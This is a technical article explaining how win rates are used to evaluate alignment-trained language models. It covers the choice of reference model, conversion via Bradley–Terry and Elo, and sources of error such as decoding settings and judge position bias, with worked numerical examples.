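# Win-rate evaluation of aligned language models: measuring a gain over a reference and judging whether it is real

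## What a win rate measures and why 50% means no change

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one language model's answer to another's. The judge, either a person or another language model, reads both answers to each prompt and picks the better one. Papers on alignment, the training that brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want, use win rates to show that a training method improved a model. The reference is the model or text that the trained model is compared with. When the reference is the same model before training, a win rate of 50% means that the judge found no net improvement.

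### Alignment training and why judges compare answers in pairs

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which does not by itself make it good at following instructions. Developers usually then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers to instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the usual sequence for the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to turn those preferences into a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from the fine-tuned version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops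 the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as much easier to implement and tune, and as a standard alternative for models with openly published weights.

A developer checking whether alignment worked can score multiple-choice questions by counting correct answers, but a request for a cover letter has no answer key. Comparing the output with a stock of model answers does not help much. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out that it is hard to collect a stock diverse enough to cover all the valid answers. People could grade each answer on a scale, but their grades are inconsistent, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing them two outputs at a time and asking which is better. Sriraman and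 Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, add that if people only ever observe comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical quality exists beyond the ordering those comparisons induce.

Language-model judges can be easier to mislead when they compare answers in pairs than when they score each answer separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that when answers had distracting features that such judges favour, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. The argument for comparing in pairs is therefore strongest for human judges.

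### The definition, and where the 50% comes from

Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for the evaluated model's answer and *y′* for the reference's answer. Let *f*(*y*, *y′*, *x*) be the verdict: 1 if the judge prefers *y*, 0 if the judge prefers *y′*, and ½ for a tie. The win rate of model *m* over reference *b* is then

$$W(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim m,\; y' \sim b}\; f(y, y', x)$$

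where the symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over answers, since a language model draws its answer at random from many possible ones and may reply differently when asked twice. Dubois and colleagues define the same quantity for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, except that their judge may return a probability between 0 and 1 in place of a flat verdict. Any actual experiment uses finitely many prompts and so only estimates *W*. Conventions on ties differ as well: Sriraman and Block count a tie as half a win, while *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties and works with the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers one model, with ½ as the point of no difference.

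Dubois and colleagues ask that any win rate, corrected or not, have two properties. A model compared with itself must score 50%, and swapping the two models must turn a win rate of *w* into 100 minus *w*. The first property follows from the second. If the order in which the judge sees the answers makes no difference, then on any pair the verdict for *y* over *y′* and the verdict for *y′* over *y* add up to 1. Averaging over prompts and answers gives, in percent, *W*(*m*, *b*) + *W*(*b*, *m*) = 100. When the same model is on both sides, the two terms are equal, so each is 50. The two copies will usually write different answers, and one may be clearly better, but over many prompts each copy produces the better answer equally often.

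If a trained model beats its starting model on 56 of 100 prompts and loses on the other 44, its win rate is 56% and the starting model's is 44%. The trained model's gain is 6 percentage points, because an untrained copy of the starting model would be expected to score 50%. The result does not mean that the model improved by 56% or that training improved its answers to 56 of the prompts, since an untrained copy would also have won many of those prompts by chance in sampling. The margin between wins and losses is 12 prompts, twice the gain, because changing six losses to wins turns an even 50–50 split into 56–44.

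A win rate can also fall below 50%, which means that training made the model worse according to the judge. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) trained a small open model, Pythia-2.8b, with many variants of a method designed to raise the win rate over its starting point. On one dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the win rates ranged from about 34% to about 70% depending on the settings.

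Sriraman and Block note that when every answer is either right or wrong, the win rate carries the same information as the average score. The evaluated model wins when it is right and the reference is wrong, loses in the opposite case, and ties otherwise, so its win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two accuracies. If the model answers 62% of questions correctly and the reference answers 50% correctly, the 12-point difference in accuracy gives a win rate of 56%, a gain of 6 points.

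A win rate of 50% means no change only when the reference is the starting model. *MixDPO* (2026) follows this practice, comparing its trained models with a supervised fine-tuned model trained on the same dataset to isolate the effect of preference training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead compares all its models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Its fine-tuned model had a win rate of 44% against Davinci003, and reinforcement learning raised this to 55%. Here 50% means parity with Davinci003, and the gain from reinforcement learning is the 11-point difference between the two win rates.

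### What a result of 50% leaves open

Two models can answer every prompt differently and still win equally often. A 50% win rate against the starting model could therefore mean that training had no effect, or that it made many responses better and about as many worse.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for computer code and half for personal advice. After training, the model wins 70% of comparisons against its earlier version on code and 30% on advice. It has become much better at code and much worse at advice, but its overall win rate is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50%. The overall win rate also depends on the mix of prompts. The same two models would give 54% with 60% code prompts and 46% with 40%. A small gain may therefore reflect the mix of prompts as much as the training, and separating the two requires the win rate for each group.

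Differences of this kind appear in real comparisons. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used the data behind an arena-style leaderboard, which ranks models by pairwise votes, to rank models separately for different kinds of preference. GPT-4 was first overall but third on conciseness, where the weaker GPT-3.5 came first. Google's Palm 2 was sixth overall and fourteenth on conciseness. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, provide a smaller piece of evidence for movement in both directions during training. They followed 100 held-out examples through a run of DPO. The overall training loss, the error that DPO tries to reduce, went down, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

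That figure concerns loss, which is a poor proxy for win rate. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case with one prompt and three possible answers in which one model has a better DPO loss than another (0.51 against 0.78, lower being better) but a worse win rate over the original model (54% against 67%). The first model improved its ranking of two mediocre answers, while the second became far more likely to give the best answer. The 27% therefore shows that training improves results on some prompts at the expense of others, but not on how many prompts a judge would have preferred the old model.

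A win rate also counts wins and ignores their size. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one, an improvement they value at 100, and model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, a win rate of 67%, although model A is worth far more to its users. They also prove that no training algorithm whose data consist only of verdicts on which of two responses is better can select the most preferred model in every case, because different preferences over whole models can produce identical verdicts. This is a worst-case result, so in many situations the model with more wins may still be the better one.

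Whitfill and Slocum argue that even repeated judgments don't reliably show how much better one answer is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in this field, the chance of preferring an answer grows with the difference in value, so a 95% preference would indicate a larger improvement than a 60% preference. But nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with it, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, though the stakes differ enormously. Preference datasets also typically hold only one comparison for each pair of answers, so no frequency can be computed. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such valuations, and their labellers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice.

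A win rate doesn't record how much better one answer is than another, and this matters more when users disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a private utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. The user chooses between two answers with a probability that depends on the difference in utility multiplied by a constant β. With a larger β, users pick the answer they prefer more reliably. If β = 10, and three quarters of users find the new model's answer better by 0.2 while the rest find it worse by 1, the majority choose the new answer about 88% of the time and the minority almost never do. The win rate is 66%, but average utility falls by 0.1. Gölz and colleagues prove a similar limit for training: if each user supplies one comparison, then for every method there are populations on which the best achievable average utility is at least about β/2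 times what the method delivers, or about five times when β = 10.

### The argument that only a win rate will do

Despite these omissions, Zhang and Ranganath argue that the win rate is the only evaluation of a model that preference data can support. Their claim is a theorem, so it depends on its assumptions. They start from the four parts of any preference dataset: a distribution of prompts, two sources of answers, and a judge who prefers one answer to another with some probability. One source is the model under evaluation, and the other, which they call the anchor, serves as the reference. They then set two conditions that any score for the model should meet.

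The first condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is only one prompt and the model and the anchor each have only one possible answer to it. The score must then be an increasing function *h* of the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Otherwise, a model could score well by giving an answer that the judge dislikes. The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires the score to weight prompts, model answers and anchor answers by how often they occur. For example, if a model answers like model P 30% of the time and like model Q the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times P's score plus 0.7 times Q's.

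The rest of the proof uses the fact that any distribution over a list of separate possibilities is a weighted mixture of single cases. Applying the second condition to the prompts, then to the model's answers, then to the anchor's answers therefore turns the score into a weighted sum over triples of one prompt and two answers. By the first condition, each triple contributes *h* applied to the judge's preference probability. The score is thus the average of *h* over prompts and answers, which Zhang and Ranganath call an *h*-win rate. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

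The theorem excludes some common measures. Ranking accuracy, the share of stored answer pairs that a model places in the right order, fails the second condition because the model might hardly ever write those answers itself. But the theorem still allows measures other than the ordinary win rate, because *h* may be any strictly increasing function, and the choice of *h* can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge prefers model A's answer to the reference's with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and prefers model B's with probability 0.99 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. The ordinary win rate puts A narrowly ahead, 60% to 59.5%. If *h* is the logarithm of the odds, which gives great weight to near-certain preferences, B is ahead by 1.60 to 0.41. Some choices of *h* also have no fixed score that means no change. If *h* is the logarithm of the probability, swapping the models does not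 mirror the score, and a model compared with itself gets a score that depends on how varied its answers are. A win rate of 50% therefore means no change because of the symmetry that Dubois and colleagues require, which the theorem's two conditions do not guarantee.

The second condition, prevalence-consistency, also assumes an answer to a question on which developers might reasonably disagree: how much each group of prompts should count. Someone who judges a model by its weakest group would give the coding and advice model above a score of 30. This rule breaks the condition because the minimum over groups is not a weighted average of them. A developer who thinks medical prompts matter more can stay within the theorem by giving them a larger share of the prompt distribution, but that judgment has to come from outside the verdicts. Zhang and Ranganath show that comparisons alone support nothing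 better than some form of win rate, which is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum's finding that comparisons alone are sometimes not enough.

Zhang and Ranganath take the judge, the prompts and the anchor as given. A win rate still satisfies both conditions if the judge rewards padding or the anchor is so weak that almost any model would beat it.

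## Choosing the reference

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem holds for any reference, so it doesn't help a developer choose one, but the choice determines what a win rate of 50% means. Alignment papers mostly use one of four references: the starting model, a model trained with a rival method, a fixed outside model, or human-written answers.

### What 50% means for each reference

Comparing a model with its own earlier version isolates the effect of training, and 50% means no net gain only in this comparison. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, do this for methods that learn from rankings of several answers instead of pairs. They start with base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each aligned model and its base answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini picks the better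 answer. Both models always choose the most likely next token, so the answers don't depend on random sampling. The win rates range from 48.57% to 94.84%. The lowest is for an aligned version of Llama 8B, where the judge slightly preferred the base model.

A version of Llama 3B had the highest win rate, while the same method brought Llama 8B to only 55.27%. Each model was compared with a different base, so these figures do not show that the smaller model now writes better answers. Base models also often continue a prompt instead of answering it, so part of a large win over one may come from learning to answer instructions at all, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning would also teach. *MixDPO* avoids this problem by using a fine-tuned model as the reference. To credit a gain to one stage of training, a developer needs to use the model from immediately before that stage as the reference.

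When two methods start from the same model and the same data, comparing their results directly shows which method the judge prefers. A win rate of 50% means that the methods tie, but it doesn't show whether, or by how much, either improved the starting model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, recommend this direct comparison whenever a new method has an obvious competitor, and they warn against drawing conclusions from it about any other pair of models. The result also depends on how much effort went into the rival. If a team tunes its own method carefully but runs the rival on default settings, its method may win 55% of comparisons through the tuning alone.

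Using a fixed outside model as the reference puts results from many papers on one scale. A benchmark's maintainers can store the outside model's answers once, and each new model then needs only one set of comparisons. However, a score of 50% means only parity with the outside model, so a trained model's score of 40% isn't enough to tell whether training improved it. The starting model might have scored 25% or 45%.

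Human-written answers are common references in summarisation, where datasets often include a summary of each text. A win rate of 50% means that the judge prefers the model's answers as often as the human ones. Of the four references, this one comes closest to answering the question an outsider would ask, but the difficulty of the comparison depends heavily on who wrote the answers. Matching a forum user's hasty summary is much easier than matching a paid expert's. Measuring the effect of training also requires comparing the starting model with the same human answers.

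### The references behind AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that *AlpacaFarm* calls Davinci003, as its reference. Newer models began to beat it on most prompts, and in version 2.0 the benchmark's maintainers replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Of the twenty systems that Dubois and colleagues list from the March 2024 leaderboard, only GPT-4 Turbo itself had a raw win rate above 35%. The same model could thus score well above 50% under the first version and well below 50% under the second, so an AlpacaEval score means little unless the version is stated.

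Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Version 0.1 had 500 prompts and used GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4, as its reference. Arena, the organisation behind the website, called this model a strong baseline. Version 2.0 uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the reference for 500 hard prompts, mostly on software and mathematics, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative writing prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces results in which both references score exactly 50.0 with no margin of error, because a reference scores 50% against itself by definition. GPT-4.1 mini also scores 50.0 on creative writing, but its score is measured and has a margin of error of nearly three points either way.

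Scores are easy to misread when a benchmark uses two references. In one such benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 51.1% on hard prompts, where its opponent is a model built for step-by-step reasoning, and 75.7% on creative writing, where its opponent is an older model from its own line. Because the opponents differ, the gap does not show that Gemini 2.5 Flash writes fiction better than it solves problems.

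### Converting between the two kinds of comparison

Some papers report a direct comparison with the starting model, and others report two scores against a common reference. The Bradley–Terry model offers a way to convert between them. It gives each model a single strength *θ*, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

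The odds of a win, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are then *e* raised to the power *θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub>. If A and B have each faced the same reference R, dividing one set of odds by the other cancels the reference's strength:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = \frac{P(A \succ R)\,/\,(1 - P(A \succ R))}{P(B \succ R)\,/\,(1 - P(B \succ R))}$$

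Suppose a starting model wins 30% of comparisons against an outside reference, and the trained model wins 33%. Their odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 and 0.33/0.67 = 0.493. The ratio of these odds is 1.149, which gives the trained model an expected win rate of 1.149/2.149 = 53.5% over the starting model. So a 3-point gain against the outside reference corresponds to 3.5 points above 50% in a direct comparison. *AlpacaFarm* reports a rise from 44% to 55% against Davinci003, which converts to an expected direct win rate of about 61%, so both gains are about 11 points.

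Leaderboards often express the same strengths as Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If *ξ* is a model's rating, then, in the form that Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\xi_B - \xi_A)/400}}$$

and the difference in rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A win rate of 52% is worth about 14 Elo points, 55% about 35, and 60% about 70. Elo differences add up, while win rates do not. If a rival method beats the starting model 60% of the time and a new method beats the rival 52% of the time, the new method stands about 84 Elo points above the starting model, which means an expected win rate of about 62%. A paper that reports only the 52% has measured the step beyond the rival, and its total improvement over the starting model could be much larger.

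Chatbot Arena's maintainers used to update the ratings after every game, as chess federations do. Ratings computed this way depend heavily on the order of the games, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note, so the site now fits the Bradley–Terry model to all its votes together.

### How a weak or strong reference squeezes scores together

The same conversion shows why a reference far from the models under test is a poor measuring instrument. Here are four pairs of models, each 3 points apart against a common reference:

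| Win rates against the common reference | Implied win rate in a direct comparison | Implied Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 53% | 53.0% | 21 |
| 30% and 33% | 53.5% | 24 |
| 10% and 13% | 57.4% | 51 |
| 3% and 6% | 67.4% | 126 |

For small differences, the direct gain is roughly the difference between the two scores divided by 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their average as a fraction. The divisor is 1 when *p* is one half and shrinks towards 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A real improvement therefore moves the score very little when the reference is far stronger or far weaker than both models.

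The bottom of the AlpacaEval leaderboard shows this effect. The five lowest systems that Dubois and colleagues list had raw win rates between 1.8% and 3.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, a range of less than 2 points, but on the Bradley–Terry conversion the highest of the five would beat the lowest about 66% of the time. Haldar and colleagues' results show the same effect at the top of the scale. Two of their methods scored 48.57% and 55.27% against the Llama 8B base, and two scored 88.26% and 94.84% against the Llama 3B base. Both gaps are just under 7 points, but the first converts to a direct win rate of about 57% and the second to about 71%.

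Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much a badly chosen reference distorts a ranking of models. They had each of five language-model judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. For each judge, they built a ranking from all the pairs and tested how closely they could reproduce it using only the comparisons with one reference. They repeated this test with each of the 22 models as the reference.

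Mid-level models made the best references, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so a correlation of 0.957 means that about 5 pairs were ordered differently from the full ranking. The ranking based on o3, the strongest model in the set, had a correlation of 0.818, or about 21 pairs ordered differently.

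As the reference, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When all the models lose to the reference, it is hard to tell from those losses which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge reaches different verdicts on them against the reference, counting a narrow loss as different from a clear one. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share for any reference.

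We can see why a mid-strength reference is best by considering a simpler judge that declares only wins and losses. If the reference beats a share *q* of the models on some prompt, two models picked at random get different verdicts with probability of about 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is one half when *q* is one half, but only 0.18 when the reference beats 90% of the models. Even with an ideal reference, therefore, about half of such verdicts don't help distinguish the two models, whereas every win or loss in a direct comparison does.

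Uninformative prompts can leave a benchmark too small for its purpose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a standard statistical test needs 617 informative prompts to detect reliably that one model does better than another on 55% of them. Getting that many takes about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the reference and 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard 2.0 has only 750.

The choice of reference affected agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst reference than with the best, depending on the judge. When the judges used all the pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. The exact sizes are less certain than the overall pattern, because the paper's tables imply two different drops for DeepSeek-V3, 0.19 and 0.26.

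"Mediocre" here means mediocre relative to the models under test. A benchmark for very strong models needs a strong reference, and its maintainers have to replace that reference as the field improves. A small pilot can help with the choice. In repeated trials with only 10 prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could already identify the least informative references, which were again the best and worst models. For an alignment paper with a modest gain to detect, the starting model is usually a suitable reference and no search is needed, because the trained model is close to it in strength.

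### When the conversion fails

The Bradley–Terry conversion assumes that one number describes each model. This can fail even with a perfectly consistent judge, because a win rate is an average over different prompts. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of coding and writing prompts. Against an outside reference, the starting model wins 5% of the time on code and 55% on writing, an average of 30%. The trained model wins 3% on code and 63% on writing, an average of 33%. Applying the conversion to the averages gives the trained model a predicted win rate of 53.5% against the starting model. Applying it to each half separately gives 37% on code and 58% on writing, which average to 47.6%, so the model with the higher score against the reference would lose the direct comparison.

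The regression that Dubois and colleagues fitted to AlpacaEval accounts for part of this. It gives each model a strength and includes a term that lets the gap between two models change with the difficulty of the instruction. It can therefore predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, and so the leaderboard with any other reference. On a single instruction, however, it still places all the models on a single scale from worst to best.

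A judge's preferences may not be transitive, meaning that it may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's instructions with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts. They then chose four sets of three models, some with large gaps in ability and some with small ones, and counted the instructions on which the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

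With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when all three were close. The higher figure is more relevant because alignment papers usually compare models that are close. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave circular preferences on 21% to 23% of instructions, regardless of the gaps between models. Choosing at random would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons depended on which answer came first.

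Answer order explains only part of the problem, because GPT-4 Turbo also produced some circular preferences on instructions where changing the order did not change its preferences. Giving the judge a checklist reduced the circles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step made order matter less but produced more circles. Allowing it to declare ties also produced more circles. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from better judging prompts as limited, and proposes removing inconsistent preferences from judges' training data.

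Averaging over hundreds of prompts hides most of these inconsistencies. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no circles among the overall win rates of their 20 models, but they did find departures from the conversion. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It won 72% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to non-transitive preferences, but differences between prompts could also produce it, as in the coding and writing example. Chance may contribute too, since with 805 prompts it typically moves a win rate of about 70% by up to 1.6 points.

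Their results on rankings look more alarming. They built 20 rankings, each with a different model as the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. But a single move can change many positions. If one model moves from last place to first, all 20 positions change, although only 19 of the 190 pairs switch order. The effect looks smaller when measured by pairs. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, a typical reference put about 11 of 231 pairs in the wrong order. A common reference is therefore good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is least dependable for two models that are nearly equal.

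Leaderboards can reduce their dependence on any one reference by comparing every model with every other and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation between Xu and colleagues' ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 82.1% to 86.3%. But a new model on a leaderboard of 20 must then be compared with 19 others instead of one reference. Xu and colleagues cut this to five by repeatedly matching the new model with models near its estimated strength, with almost no loss of agreement. An alignment paper with a starting model, a rival and a new method has only three pairs to compare, so judging them all directly takes three verdicts per prompt, the same number as judging each model against an outside reference.

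## Running the comparison: prompts, sampling, answer order and ties

Once a developer has chosen the reference, running the comparison takes six steps:

1. Fix a set of prompts that played no part in training or selecting the model.
2. Generate an answer to every prompt from each model under stated decoding settings, the rules by which a model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Hide the models' names, so that the judge sees only "answer A" and "answer B".
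4. Present the prompt and both answers to the judge, with written instructions on what makes an answer better.
5. Record the verdict and, in many setups, ask again with the answers in the opposite order.
6. Average the verdicts over all the prompts.

Most of these steps allow several reasonable choices, and some of those choices can change the score by more than the 2- or 3-point gain a paper may report.

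### From verdicts to a score

According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's developers chose its 805 instructions to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers to each instruction in random order. The win rate is the average probability it assigns to the evaluated model's answers.

A judge that returns a probability can produce a very different score from one that has to pick a winner. If the judge gives the evaluated model a 0.6 probability of winning on every prompt, the average is 60%, but a judge that always picked the likelier winner would give 100%. The two methods can also put different models ahead. With a probability of 0.55 on 60 prompts and 0.10 on the other 40, the average is 37%, while picking the likelier winner on each prompt gives 60%. Haldar and colleagues use AlpacaEval's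 prompts but require their judge to return an ordering of the two answers, so their win rates would not be on the same scale as the leaderboard's even if the reference were the same.

Some benchmarks grade each comparison on a scale that is finer than a choice between two answers but coarser than a probability. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark that has models propose hypotheses, counts a clear win as 1, a slight win as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, a slight loss as 0.25, and a clear loss as 0. A model that is slightly better on every prompt therefore scores 75%.

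### Keeping the test prompts separate

A model trained on the test prompts can learn good answers to them without improving on any others. To prevent this in their dataset, Haldar and colleagues removed duplicates and divided 4,000 prompts into training, validation and test sets before generating any answers, so two answers to the same prompt can't end up in different sets. They also left out questions from TruthfulQA, a common test of factual accuracy, to reduce overlap with it.

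Choosing a model by its score on the test prompts also inflates the result, even if the model never trains on them. With 805 prompts and plain choices, chance typically moves a win rate near 50% by about 1.8 points. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training), all exactly as good as the starting model. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 53.3% on average. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still matters when the claimed gain is 3 points. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts would bring its expected score back to 50%.

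*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) avoids this by testing a checkpoint every 200 training steps on separate validation sets and keeping the one with the best reward score. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang et al., 2025) trains on one part of each dataset and measures the win rate on another. The trained model won 65.9% of comparisons with its starting model on one dataset and 62.3% on the other. Because the test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, these figures show improvement only on that kind of prompt. Showing that it carries over to other kinds would require a separate benchmark.

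AlpacaEval's prompts are public, and its developers built it as a tool for improving Alpaca. Dubois and colleagues report that once it became a leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's biases, such as its bias toward long answers. A team that has checked its progress against AlpacaEval for months has been choosing model versions by their scores on the test prompts, whether or not it trained on them.

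### What greedy decoding removes and hides

With greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely next token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and less likely tokens appear more often.

Haldar and colleagues use greedy decoding, which removes sampling variation, so they attribute any difference to what the models learned. The win rate still depends on the prompts in the set and on the particular training run.

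Greedy decoding also tests only one answer per prompt instead of averaging over a model's possible answers, which can hide or exaggerate a gain. Suppose that on some prompt each model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, which differ at the first token. The starting model gives the good answer 60% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time. With greedy decoding, both give the good answer and tie, for a score of 50%. With random sampling, the trained model's win rate is 65%. If the probabilities are instead 49% and 51%, the trained model always wins under greedy decoding, though its win rate under sampling is only 51%. If users will receive sampled answers, a developer should test sampled answers, preferably several per prompt.

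The random numbers used in sampling can also affect the results. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares ordinary sampling with sampling in which both models use the same random numbers. For a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the number of ties by 11% to 24%, depending on the opponent. Win rates generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed.

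The limit on answer length is another decoding setting that affects the result. Haldar and colleagues allow 1,024 new tokens, while Jindal and colleagues use a generation length of 512. If training makes a model's answers longer, a tight limit will cut off the trained model's answers more often than the reference's.

### How much answer order matters

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models as judges on 100 pairs of answers, and separated position bias from ordinary randomness by also repeating the comparisons in the same order. The repeats changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict half the time. In larger tests, swapping changed 32% to 50% of verdicts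 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 17% to 38% on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that one judge, fixed to a single version and run at temperature 0 on a hosted platform, changed about 2.9% of its verdicts on repeated runs. Raising the judge's temperature makes this much worse. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

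The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places. It doesn't measure whether the judge leans towards the first answer or the second. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with a model as the judge, found nearly equal flip rates in two studies, 8.8% and 8.5%. In one, the judge leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 points. In the other, the flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled, leaving a lean of 0.3 points.

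Norman and colleagues measured the lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer, with every pair shown in both orders. The lean was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, the flip rate must be at least twice the lean, so swapping the order changed Qwen 3 8B's verdict on at least 38% of pairs and GPT-5.4's on at least 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have flipped on many pairs, because a lean near zero doesn't rule out a high flip rate. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the judges that repeated their verdicts most reliably, so a repeatability check would not have exposed their lean.

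The same judge can favor the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used article summaries, order affected its verdict in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of them it chose the second answer in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such comparisons, although its position bias on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. A developer therefore has to deal with position bias in the comparison itself rather than look up a figure for the judge and subtract it.

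### Four remedies for position bias

Suppose a judge compares a trained model with its starting model on 100 prompts, sees each pair of answers in both orders, and never declares a tie. It prefers the trained model both times on 40 prompts and the starting model both times on 30. On the remaining 30, it picks whichever answer comes second.

| Treatment of answer order | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
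| Trained model always first | 40% |
| Trained model always second | 70% |
| Random order, one verdict per prompt | 55% on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 55% |
| Both orders, inconsistent pairs counted as ties worth half a win | 55% |
| Both orders, inconsistent pairs discarded | 57.1% |

A fixed order can make the trained model look much worse or much better than it is. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which corrects this on average and needs only one verdict per prompt, but the result on each of the 30 order-dependent prompts is then random. If the same proportion of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts depended on order, this randomness would typically move the win rate by about 1 point, which hardly matters for a 15-point gain but is a serious problem for a 2-point one.

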